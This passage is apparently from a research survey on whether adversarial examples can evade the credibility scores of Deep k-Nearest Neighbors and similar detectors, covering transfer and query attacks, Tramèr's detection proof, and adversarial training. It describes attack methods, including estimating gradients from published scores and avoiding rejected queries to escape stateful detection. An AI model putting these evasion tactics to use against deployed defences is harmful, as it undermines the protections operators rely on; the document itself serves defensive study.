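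The case that high credibility requires a large change is much weaker for the thresholds and data that a defender would normally care about. The attacks needed large changes at thresholds that reject a quarter or more of legitimate digits. On harder images, where legitimate inputs have more mixed neighbours, the same threshold allows more votes for other labels, and the attacker may not need to change the first layer's votes. The results on ImageNet also make it risky to assume that a high score requires a visible change. A convincing test would run DkNN on natural photographs, set a threshold that rejects about 5% of legitimate inputs, and attack the label and the votes together, with several weightings of the two.

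No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have targeted DkNN's credibility, although researchers still use the method. *DANCE* (2026) includes a one-layer version as a baseline for producing prediction sets and evaluates it on accuracy, set size and how often the sets contain the true label. *Explainable and Robust Millimeter Wave Beam Alignment for AI-Native 6G Networks* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses DkNN to help a base station choose among 128 narrow radio beams, and reports that it is up to five times more robust than softmax at detecting outliers. Khan and colleagues made the altered inputs with the fast gradient sign method, which does not take credibility into account.

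## Does it help if the attacker cannot see the model?

Hiding the model makes an attack harder, but it probably doesn't make a credibility check safe. An attacker can still build a copy of the defence, attack the copy and submit the resulting images to the real system. Such transfer attacks have beaten detectors similar to DkNN. In a query attack, the attacker instead sends many slightly different inputs to the real system and learns from its answers. No published study appears to have used queries to raise a conformal credibility score.

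### Attacking a copy of the defence

To pass a credibility threshold by transfer, an altered image must get enough votes from training images that the attacker may never have seen. The attacker can train a substitute network on similar data, build a DkNN on top of it, and run a white-box attack such as Sitawarin and Wagner's on this copy. Not knowing the calibration set is a minor handicap, because more votes for a label never lower its credibility and the attacker can aim for as many as possible.

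Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked a detector that uses the network's last hidden layer to measure how close an image is to training images of the predicted class. They describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST, an attacker with full knowledge needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. They then gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%. The attack still worked, with changes of the same size.

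That attacker knew the network. In another of their MNIST tests, the attacker and the defender each trained a network on half of the data, with an extra class for adversarial examples. Images made on the attacker's network fooled the defender's 98% of the time, but the average change was 5.3, compared with 2.26 for an attacker who could see the model. Hiding the model therefore more than doubled the change needed. The extra class added only 4%, since images transferred between two undefended networks with a change of 5.1. Carlini and Wagner say people can begin to notice MNIST changes of 3.81, so hiding the model was a real obstacle here.

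An attacker can also leave a safety margin, as Carlini and Wagner did in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and rebuild an image, and rejects images that they rebuild badly. The attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoders, and trained 32 others to practise on. MagNet's threshold rejected 0.1% of legitimate images, so the attacker practised against a stricter one that rejected 1%. The attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images, with changes 37% larger than those needed without MagNet, and on all CIFAR-10 images, with changes 50% larger. Similarly, an attacker could aim for a credibility of 0.3 on the copy to pass a threshold of 0.1 on the original.

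The attacker's copy may not need the same type of detector as the defender's model. In *VTarbel* (2025), the attacker is one of several parties that jointly run a model, each holding different features of the same records. The defender used a density-based detector on CIFAR-10. An attacker who practised on an autoencoder succeeded 88.8% of the time with one network and 90.4% with another, compared with 88.3% and 88.2% after practising on a density-based detector.

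### The soft nearest neighbour loss

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, retrained the network underneath DkNN to make credibility more informative, and tested the result with transfer attacks. Their loss measures how mixed the classes are at a given layer. Imagine picking one neighbour at random for each of the b examples in a batch, with closer neighbours more likely. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour has the same label:

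L = −(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

Here xᵢ is an example's representation at that layer and yᵢ is its label. The temperature T controls how much distance matters. Suppose an example has one neighbour of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 4. With T = 1, the chance of picking the neighbour of its own class is 95% and the loss is 0.05. With T = 10, the chance falls to 57% and the loss rises to 0.55. Frosst and colleagues use whichever temperature gives the lowest loss.

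The loss L is low when the classes are well separated. Frosst and colleagues trained for a high L by minimising the usual classification loss plus α times the sum of L over the hidden layers, with α negative. The network therefore had to mix the classes in its hidden layers and still separate them at the end.

The reasoning is that ordinary training gathers each class into its own clusters, and the network may behave inconsistently on an input that belongs to none of them. Mixed layers instead group images by features that several classes share, so an outlier should have fewer neighbours from the predicted class than a legitimate image does. In a two-dimensional plot of first-layer representations on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial images overlapped with real ones in the ordinary network but formed a separate group in the retrained one.

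That plot doesn't show whether DkNN would give the separate group of images low credibility, because DkNN ignores how far away an image's neighbours are. The group gets low credibility only if its nearest training images have labels other than the predicted one. Mixing the classes also gives legitimate images more neighbours with other labels, so an altered image can have more of them and still pass.

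Mixing by itself may not be what helps. Frosst and colleagues also tried maximising the triplet loss, which compares each example with one example of its own class and one of another. On MNIST this seemed to have the opposite effect on credibility. In a toy example with points in a plane, maximising the triplet loss packed the points around a circle, whereas their own loss spread them out.

They also checked whether mixing conflicts with resistance to attack. An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples had a higher soft nearest neighbour loss than an ordinary network at both convolutional layers (2.21 against 1.39, and 1.97 against 0.75), but a lower loss at the fully connected layer (0.46 against 1.75).

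### Results on SVHN

Frosst and colleagues compared DkNN on ordinary and retrained networks, using the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods with ℓ∞ limits from 0.01 to 0.5. They gave the attacker three levels of access:

- In the white-box tests, both attacks used the gradients of the network under attack.
- With "source knowledge", the attacker ran the basic iterative method on a different network trained with the same loss, then transferred the images.
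- With "zero knowledge", the attacker always transferred images from an ordinary network.

For each limit, they plotted DkNN's average credibility against its accuracy. Credibility tracked accuracy more closely in the retrained networks in every setting, and they report the same pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Retraining didn't reduce accuracy on clean images. The best SVHN run's accuracy rose from 87.63% to 88.81%.

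They explicitly do not claim robustness to adversarial examples, and neither attack tries to keep credibility high.

Average credibility is also a poor guide to what a threshold would catch. Suppose accuracy is 30% and mean credibility is 0.3. If the correct predictions all score 1 and the wrong ones all score 0, a threshold of 0.1 works perfectly. If every image has a credibility of 0.3, the same threshold rejects nothing, yet the point on the plot is the same. Results for the largest attacks are also not very informative, because a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image a uniform grey.

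### Why test transfer when white-box attacks are stronger?

A white-box attack can fail because its gradients are useless rather than because the model is robust. Training may have made the gradients tiny or misleading, which is called gradient masking. Adversarial images made on a substitute model don't depend on the target's gradients, so they can expose the problem. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats better results from black-box attacks as a sign of gradient masking. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) made this comparison on an earlier nearest-neighbour defence and found, as expected, that attacking it directly did more damage than using images made on a substitute.

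One of Frosst and colleagues' own findings weakens their claim that their transfer tests rule out most common forms of gradient masking. The gradients of two ordinary networks tended to line up, but a retrained network's gradients didn't line up with those of an ordinary network or another retrained network. Images made on retrained networks also had little effect on ordinary ones. If images transfer poorly to and from retrained networks, a transfer attack will look weak whether or not the gradients are masked.

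A query attack would be a better check because it uses the target model's own outputs. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares white-box attacks with SPSA, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs.

### What a published score gives away

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate a gradient by adding a small random change to an image, subtracting the same change, and comparing the two scores. With n random changes uᵢ of scale σ, the estimate is

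g = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where P is the score for the class that the attacker wants. They attacked an ImageNet classifier with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and varied what it returned:

| Information returned | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

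A system that publishes credibility alongside its label resembles the middle row. The attack in that row starts from a real image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original picture while keeping the target label ranked first. This would suit an attack on credibility, because the starting image usually has high credibility and the attacker only has to keep it from falling below the threshold. The score doesn't have to be a probability. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google Cloud Vision, whose scores didn't add up to 1.

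Attackers now need far fewer queries against undefended classifiers. The attack in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines substitute models with queries. It fooled one network on all 100 test images, with an average of 1.64 queries per image. Queries can also help build the substitute model. *When Not to Classify* (2017) cites earlier work in which roughly ten thousand queries were enough to imitate a commercial classifier closely.

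DkNN's credibility is hard to attack by estimating its gradient, because it changes in jumps and the estimate would usually be zero. Ilyas and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had only labels. They added random noise to many copies of the image and used the share that kept the target label as a substitute score. An attacker could count the noisy copies that DkNN both mislabels and accepts, which would work even if the defender never published the credibility. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also needs only the final decision, and it lets the attacker choose what counts as success, which here could be a wrong label that DkNN accepts.

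Hiding the score is still worthwhile, since removing it from what the attacker sees in the table's middle row multiplies the number of queries by about 54. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) propose publishing slightly distorted probabilities that keep the same top label but point the attacker in the wrong direction. They prefer this to random distortion, such as the scaling in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), because attackers can average randomness away. A defender could distort a published credibility score similarly, but the decision to accept or reject would still leak information.

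### The cost of being rejected

Every rejection may draw attention to the attacker. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) therefore assigns a small penalty to each query and a much larger additional penalty to each flagged query. A query is flagged if the classifier puts it in the class the attacker wants to avoid. In the paper's tests of existing label-only attacks, at least half of the queries were flagged. The most efficient attack, RayS, typically used 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

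Attacks designed to avoid flagged queries reduced their number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but usually needed more queries overall. An attacker can approach the decision boundary in small steps from the side where queries are not flagged, instead of repeatedly halving the distance to it, so that only the last step is flagged. A published credibility score would make this easier, since the attacker could see it falling and turn back before being rejected.

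False rejections also make an attacker somewhat harder to detect. With a threshold of 0.1, the defence may reject up to 10% of an honest user's inputs, so a few rejections don't show that an account is attacking. An account with 244 rejections in 328 queries would stand out, but the attacker could lower its rejection rate to 10% by adding about 2,100 images that the defence accepts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which looks for attacks in the stream of queries, assumes that attackers may hide among harmless queries or use several accounts.

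### What a query test of credibility would need

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) reports the closest existing test, using a classifier that rejects inputs with a low softmax probability. The attacks included three query methods designed to maximise the probability of a wrong class. The threshold rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. On SVHN, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, the error rate among inputs that could pass the threshold was 99.9% for an ordinary network and 39.1% for one trained to assign low confidence to altered images. These figures are the worst case across white-box and black-box attacks, so they don't show how well query attacks work alone.

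Recent work on classifiers that can abstain has mostly used gradient-based attacks. Gursoy and Mansard gave their attacker full access to the detector, including its calibration parameters. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses projected gradient descent. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) evaluates attacks mainly by the size of the prediction sets, not by the credibility of a wrong label.

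To test DkNN against an attacker who can only query it, researchers would first set a credibility threshold that rejects, say, 5% of legitimate images. The attacker would start with an accepted image of the wrong class and move it towards the original, once with the credibility score visible and once with only the label and the decision to accept or reject. Both times, the researchers should report the success rate, the size of the change, the total number of queries, and how many were rejected. They should also run a white-box attack limited to changes of the same size, because if the query attack did better, the white-box attack was too weak.

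One run per image wouldn't be enough. In the 2019 test, the best single attack on the retrained network produced an error rate of 23.6%. When the researchers took the most successful of 84 attempts on each image, the rate rose to 39.1%.

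## Is rejecting attacks any easier than classifying them correctly?

Rejecting attacks is probably easier, but not by much. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any defence that rejects or correctly labels every altered input within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2. That classifier is far too slow to use, so the proof doesn't rule out a strong detector, but it suggests that claims of one deserve as much suspicion as claims of a record-breaking classifier. Most detectors that looked strong have failed against attackers who knew about them.

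### Ten detectors that attackers got past

In the 2017 study that likened one detector to a nearest-neighbour classifier, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their usual attack, which isn't designed to evade detectors, and then designed attacks on individual detectors where the first results were inconclusive. Changes in the table are mean ℓ2 norms, and results are for MNIST unless marked otherwise. Principal components are the directions in which data vary most.

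| Detector | Attacker ignores it | Attacker targets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Catches 98.5% | Change rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | Catches 98% | Change rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Second network that reads hidden layers (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, with 28% false rejections | Change rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attacker alters only the first components |
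| Classifier that sees only the first components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of hidden layers | First stage catches 62%, with 37% false rejections | – |
| Statistical comparison of batches | Misses batches of 100 attacked images | – |
| Density of training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Change rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
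| Disagreement when random units are switched off | Catches 75% (95% on CIFAR-10) | Change rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | Stops 80% | No increase |

Three of the ten detectors use the network's hidden layers, as DkNN does. The second network in the third row caught 99% of images from weaker attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method. That fell to 81% under a stronger attack, even before the attacker took the detector into account.

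The density detector is the most similar to DkNN. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from, even though the attack was not designed to raise it. On MNIST the attacker had to raise the density deliberately, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that disappeared only when the altered image had a higher density than half of the training images. This is equivalent to requiring a p-value of at least 0.5 relative to those images. The change needed to achieve this was about as large as the changes that later gave high credibility on DkNN. The detector's good performance on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-10.

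An adaptive test can easily make a detector look stronger than it is, as happened with the one that switches off random units. When Carlini and Wagner first targeted it, it still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their own objective, which varied over several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance its terms. They then searched for images that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken, because it raised the change needed to fool the network undetected on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, although the altered photographs still looked normal.

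Adaptive attacks have continued to break defences of all kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that they broke seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference and all thirteen in a later study, and that no current defence satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr's proof applies to any defence D that either labels an input or rejects it. D is robust on a legitimate input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered input within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as a failure, so a defence that rejects everything isn't robust.

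Now use D to build a classifier C that always gives a label. When C receives an input z, it does the following:

1. Run D on z. If D accepts z, output D's label.
2. If D rejects z, search for any input w within ε/2 of z that D accepts, and output D's label for w.
3. If there is no such w, guess.

Suppose D is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z. C will label z correctly:

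- If D accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x.
- If D rejects z, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and D accepts it.
- The search may find some other input w instead of x. By the triangle inequality, w is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since D accepts w, its label for w must be the correct label for x.

Running C doesn't require knowing which input the attacker started from. The argument holds for each input separately, so if D is robust on 80% of inputs at distance ε, C is robust on at least 80% at distance ε/2. C is also at least as accurate as D on unaltered inputs, since it gives the same label as D whenever D gives one.

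Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ do. It doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image when only the patch's size is limited.

Tramèr also proved a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a defence that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has another input within ε/2 of it with a different label. Suppose this defence accepted an altered input z with the wrong label, at a distance of at most ε from the original input x. The classifier would then give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of z, including the midpoint between x and z. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier gives the correct label, so this is impossible. The construction can reduce accuracy on unaltered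 inputs, because it rejects any that lie close to a boundary between classes.

Together, the two results imply that a defence that can reject inputs can withstand changes twice as large as one that must classify them, if computing time is unlimited. Defences with mathematical guarantees come close to this ratio. Tramèr cites a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 brightness levels per pixel, and a detector with 37% for changes of up to 8.

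### What the slow search costs

The search for w takes the most computation. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by up to 4 levels, there are 9^3,072 candidates, or about 10^2,931. Gradient descent might find an accepted image much sooner, and the label D gives it would be correct if D is robust on the original. But gradient descent can also miss every accepted image, in which case C's output is only a guess.

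One could therefore object that the theorem has little bearing on practical defences, since a fast detector might exist even if every robust classifier is slow. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. Adversarially trained classifiers already label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack but do much worse on new images, which suggests that they lack data. C uses no training data beyond what went into D. If lack of data is what limits robustness, C should be about as hard to obtain as a fast classifier with the same robustness.

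That reply is a judgement about the evidence, and the theorem doesn't depend on it. Researchers have built artificial problems in which computing power limits robustness, and Tramèr accepts that slow methods could plausibly improve guaranteed defences. I put more weight on the track record, because later attacks often broke the detectors whose claims implied the most remarkable classifiers.

### A test for claims about detectors

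To check a claim, Tramèr converts it into a robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the defence is robust. If a paper reports error rates separately, then

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false rejection rate + missed-attack rate + ordinary error rate).

This is a lower bound, since one input may count towards more than one kind of error. He then compares the result with the best classifier known in 2021 for changes half as large. Of 14 published detectors, 12 made claims that implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art. Four of the 14 show the range:

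| What the detector examines | Dataset and attack limit | Claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local geometry of hidden-layer outputs | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mixture models of hidden-layer outputs | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Effect of random noise on the logits | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

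None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered every attack. Passing the test, as in the last row, shows only that the claim wasn't extraordinary, not that the detector works.

The same test applies to credibility. A hypothetical DkNN for CIFAR-10 mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs and, with a threshold of 0.1, rejects 10% of them. If its designers reported that it misses attacks on only 3% of photographs when each pixel can move by 8 levels, its robust accuracy would be at least 82%. The construction in the proof would turn it into a slow classifier with the same accuracy against changes of 4 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached about 79%, so a missed-attack rate below 6% would imply a new record. With a threshold of 0.01, which rejects only 1% of legitimate photographs, any rate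 below 15% would imply one. The conformal guarantee helps with only one of the three error rates, the false rejections.

DkNN's results on MNIST raise no such suspicion. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack results imply that, with a threshold of 0.1, DkNN has a robust accuracy between 68% and 77% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. By the proof, it could be turned into a slow classifier with similar accuracy at a limit of 0.1. Tramèr lists an adversarially trained classifier that already gets 94% at 0.25 without rejecting any inputs.

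### Combining p-values across layers

Raghuram and colleagues compute a p-value at each layer and then combine the p-values, which preserves some of the information that DkNN loses by summing neighbour counts over all layers.

They also replace DkNN's count of dissenting neighbours. Let kᵢ be the number of an input's k neighbours that belong to class i, and πᵢ the usual share of class i among the neighbours of legitimate inputs with the same predicted label. The layer's score is

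T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ)).

Suppose that images classified as 3s usually have 90% 3s, 9% 8s and 1% 1s among their 75 neighbours. An image with 67 neighbours that are 3s gets a score of 0.9 if the other eight are 8s, and 18.4 if they are 1s. DkNN would count eight neighbours from other classes in both cases.

The layer's p-value compares this score with those of legitimate inputs that have the same predicted label. Raghuram and colleagues tried two main ways of combining these p-values. Fisher's method adds up their logarithms, and the harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and inverts the result. Two invented inputs with four layers each show the difference:

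| p-values at the four layers | Fisher's method | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.01, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Fisher's method treats the two inputs almost alike, whereas the harmonic mean reacts strongly to a single unusual layer. Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, and those from a network's layers aren't independent. This matters less because the defender sets the final threshold from the scores of legitimate inputs, so the combined number doesn't have to be a true p-value.

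The detector repeats the calculation for every class that could be the true one. It then divides the largest combined p-value among the other classes by the combined p-value for the predicted class, and takes the logarithm of the result as its final score. An adversarial example should score high because it looks unusual for the predicted class but ordinary for its true class.

The choice between Fisher's method and the harmonic mean made little difference. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks attacked images above legitimate ones, with 1 as a perfect score. For projected gradient descent on SVHN with changes of one brightness level, it was 0.738 with Fisher's method, 0.730 with the harmonic mean, and 0.635 with only the last layer. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the last layer alone did as well as all the layers together, which makes sense because the attack works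 on the logits.

Raghuram and colleagues' detector beat DkNN in almost every test, and DkNN did well in some settings and badly in others. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DkNN against attacks not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, DkNN rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a clean one only 51% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. On ImageNet, the range was 69% to 89%.

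Raghuram and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack. It minimises

‖δ‖² + λ log N(c) − λ log N(c′),

where N(c) and N(c′) are smoothed counts of neighbours from the correct class c and the target class c′, added up over all layers. A training image at distance d counts as e^(−d²/σ²), so the counts have a usable gradient. The attack looks for the smallest λ, and so roughly the smallest change, that makes the defence give a different label.

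This attack tests the label fairly but is a weak test of the detector, because its objective doesn't include the layers' p-values or the final score, and there is no reason to continue the search once the label has changed. Even so, the version that uses Fisher's method got much worse at detecting attacks on MNIST as the changes grew. The detector performed well on most other tests.

Tramèr argues that the detector's reported robustness is implausibly high. On MNIST, it reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks with ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, at a false rejection rate of 20%. That limit is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often submit a real image of a different digit. On CIFAR-10, the reported error rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 limit of 4, while the best classifier he knew of achieved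 10% at a limit of 2. He concludes that a stronger attack would probably break the detector.

### Detectors under direct attack in 2025 and 2026

The newer detectors do better under direct attack, but not well enough to rely on alone. Yun and colleagues propose a detector with two parts. The first reconstructs the outputs of earlier hidden layers from the last one and looks for large errors at a few layers. The second checks how much the prediction shifts when the image is slightly transformed. They rank both results against those for clean images, combine them, and set the threshold by the conformal rule.

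Against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the detector ranked attacked CIFAR-10 images above clean ones 99.99% of the time. A further attack targeted the classifier and the combined score together, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. With 5% false rejections, only 21% to 23% of the images that the classifier had labelled correctly withstood this attack. Allowing 50% false rejections raised that share to between 69% and 75%.

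With an adversarially trained classifier, about 93% withstood the attack at 5% false rejections. Much of the improvement seems to come from the classifier, since the same change also took an older detector from 19% to 93%, at 25% false rejections. If I assume that the trained classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly, the result implies a robust accuracy of at least 79%. That equals Tramèr's figure for the best classifier at half the perturbation limit, so his test wouldn't flag the result. Yun and colleagues tried only three weightings of the attack's two aims, and they say stronger attacks are still needed.

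*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) directly attacked four standard detectors, including one based on softmax probability and one on Mahalanobis distance. With the same limit of 8 levels, 97% to 100% of successful attacks got past the detectors. On CIFAR-10, images aimed at the Mahalanobis detector almost always looked more normal to it than clean images did.

Their own detector is a second network, trained on attacks against itself. It rejects an image if it gives the classifier's label an unusually low probability, compared with calibration images that received the same label. Between 51% and 57% of attacks got past it. With an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 instead, about 95% got past it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

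Image size may explain part of that difference. Moving every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, so the ℓ2 attacker had much more room. The same shift in an STL-10 image of the usual 96 × 96 pixels gives 5.2, so the ℓ2 limit was tighter there by this measure.

Tramèr's proof concerns decisions about one input at a time, so it doesn't cover detectors that judge several inputs together. *USAD* (2026) compares whole sets of images, and its adaptive attack alters a set to increase the classifier's errors and lower the detector's statistic. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* looks for suspicious sequences of queries, and reports that an adaptive attack got through only by adding a large amount of noise. This kind of detector can't detect an attacker who searches for an adversarial image on a private copy of the model and submits only the finished image.

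## Can training or certified scores stop an attacker from raising credibility?

Neither training nor certified scores completely stop an attacker from raising credibility. Adversarial training increases the change an attacker needs to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier, but the published tests measure accuracy or the size of the change, not credibility. Robust conformal prediction guarantees that the true label usually stays plausible under small attacks. A wrong label can still get high credibility, so the guarantee mainly helps a defender who also rejects inputs with several plausible labels.

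### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the trainer repeatedly attacks the current network on a batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

max J(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where J is the loss on the true label y. The trained network should respond less to small changes. Its hidden layers should also respond less, which matters for DkNN because an attacker then has to alter the image more to reach neighbours of another class.

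Sitawarin and Wagner tested this in 2020. They trained the MNIST network against 40-step attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 3, then ran nearest-neighbour classifiers on its layers. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the mean ℓ2 change needed to cause a wrong label.

| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network alone | 98.8%, 1.40 | 96.5%, 2.83 |
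| DkNN on four layers | 98.8%, 1.75 | 97.7%, 2.46 |
| Neighbours at the last convolutional layer only | 99.1%, 1.52 | 98.7%, 2.30 |

Adversarial training increased the size of the change needed to fool DkNN by 40%, but DkNN was still easier to fool than the adversarially trained network alone. This is probably because the training objective directly protects only the network's final output, not the neighbours in the hidden layers. However, DkNN recovered about half of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training.

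An earlier paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019), suggested the opposite. It used 75 neighbours at the third convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network. Fooling this classifier took a mean change of 3.04, compared with 2.91 for the network alone. However, Sitawarin and Wagner used a version of their 2019 attack, which was probably too weak. In the 2020 tests, that older attack needed a mean change of 2.93 to fool the single-layer classifier in the table's last row, which would have made it seem harder to fool than the network alone, at 2.83. The newer attack needed only 2.30.

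Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave an even more misleading result. Adversarial examples for that version were hard to find with the 2019 attack, so the version looked very robust. The label-only Boundary Attack then found adversarial changes averaging about 2.0 on the first hundred test images.

The 2020 paper gives no separate figure for high-credibility attacks on adversarially trained features, so training might increase the difficulty of those attacks by more or less than 40%.

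### Training the neighbours directly

Wang and colleagues also turned their ASK loss into a training method. For an altered image x′ with true class y, the loss at one layer is

L = −log [s_y / (s_y + Σ_{c≠y} s_c)],

where s_c adds up e^A over several reference images of class c, and A is the similarity between x′ and a reference image, divided by a temperature. The loss is low when the altered image is much more similar to images of its own class than to the others. Training therefore separates the classes in the hidden layers, whereas Frosst and colleagues had tried to mix them.

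The method attacks each training image twice, once targeting the network's output and once targeting the neighbours, and minimises the sum of the two losses. Wang and colleagues then tested DkNN with their own neighbour attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Layers used by DkNN | Accuracy after ordinary adversarial training | Accuracy after ASK training |
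| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Block 3 | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Block 4 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blocks 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette | Block 3 | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette | Block 4 | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette | Blocks 3 and 4 | 34.5% | 35.8% |

The gains look real but modest. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 reduced accuracy at block 4 on CIFAR-10 only from 43.6% to 42.9%, so the gain there isn't just the result of stopping the attack too early. Any loss that acts on the neighbours might produce much of that gain, since adding the soft nearest neighbour loss to adversarial training gave 41.7%. The ASK attack also uses nearly the same loss as the training, and an attack with a different loss might reduce accuracy further.

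In every row, more than half of the attacked images still got the wrong label. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those errors a credibility threshold would reject. Training could raise or lower that number, depending on whether it makes the neighbours of legitimate images more or less unanimous.

Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, also changed the set of images that the classifier searches for neighbours. Their method, DAEkNN, starts from an adversarially trained network. It searches the clean training images and attacked copies of them separately, then combines the two votes, giving more weight to whichever set of neighbours is closer. An attacked image of a cat may have few clean cat images nearby but still lie close to attacked cat images from the training set.

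On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy under attack rose from 0.06% for DkNN on an ordinary network to 50.5% for DAEkNN. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 78.4%. On MNIST, with changes of up to 80 levels, accuracy under attack rose from 0.06% to 68.3%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Adversarial training accounts for most of the CIFAR-10 gain. Accuracy under attack was still 46.7% without the altered copies, but it was 13.1% when they were used with an ordinary network.

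The attack in these tests was ten steps of projected gradient descent on the network's own loss, so it ignored the neighbours. In the ASK results, an attack that targeted the neighbours reduced DkNN's accuracy to 41.0% on a similar adversarially trained network, using the same two blocks, compared with 46.7% here. DAEkNN's accuracy against an informed attacker is therefore probably below the reported 50.5%. The DAEkNN paper reports no credibility scores.

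### Limiting how far a score can move

Test results for a trained defence depend on the strength of the attack used, whereas a certificate is a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. The 2019 paper *Defending Against Adversarial Examples* includes a simple certificate for nearest neighbours. It uses a Lipschitz network, which increases the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor L.

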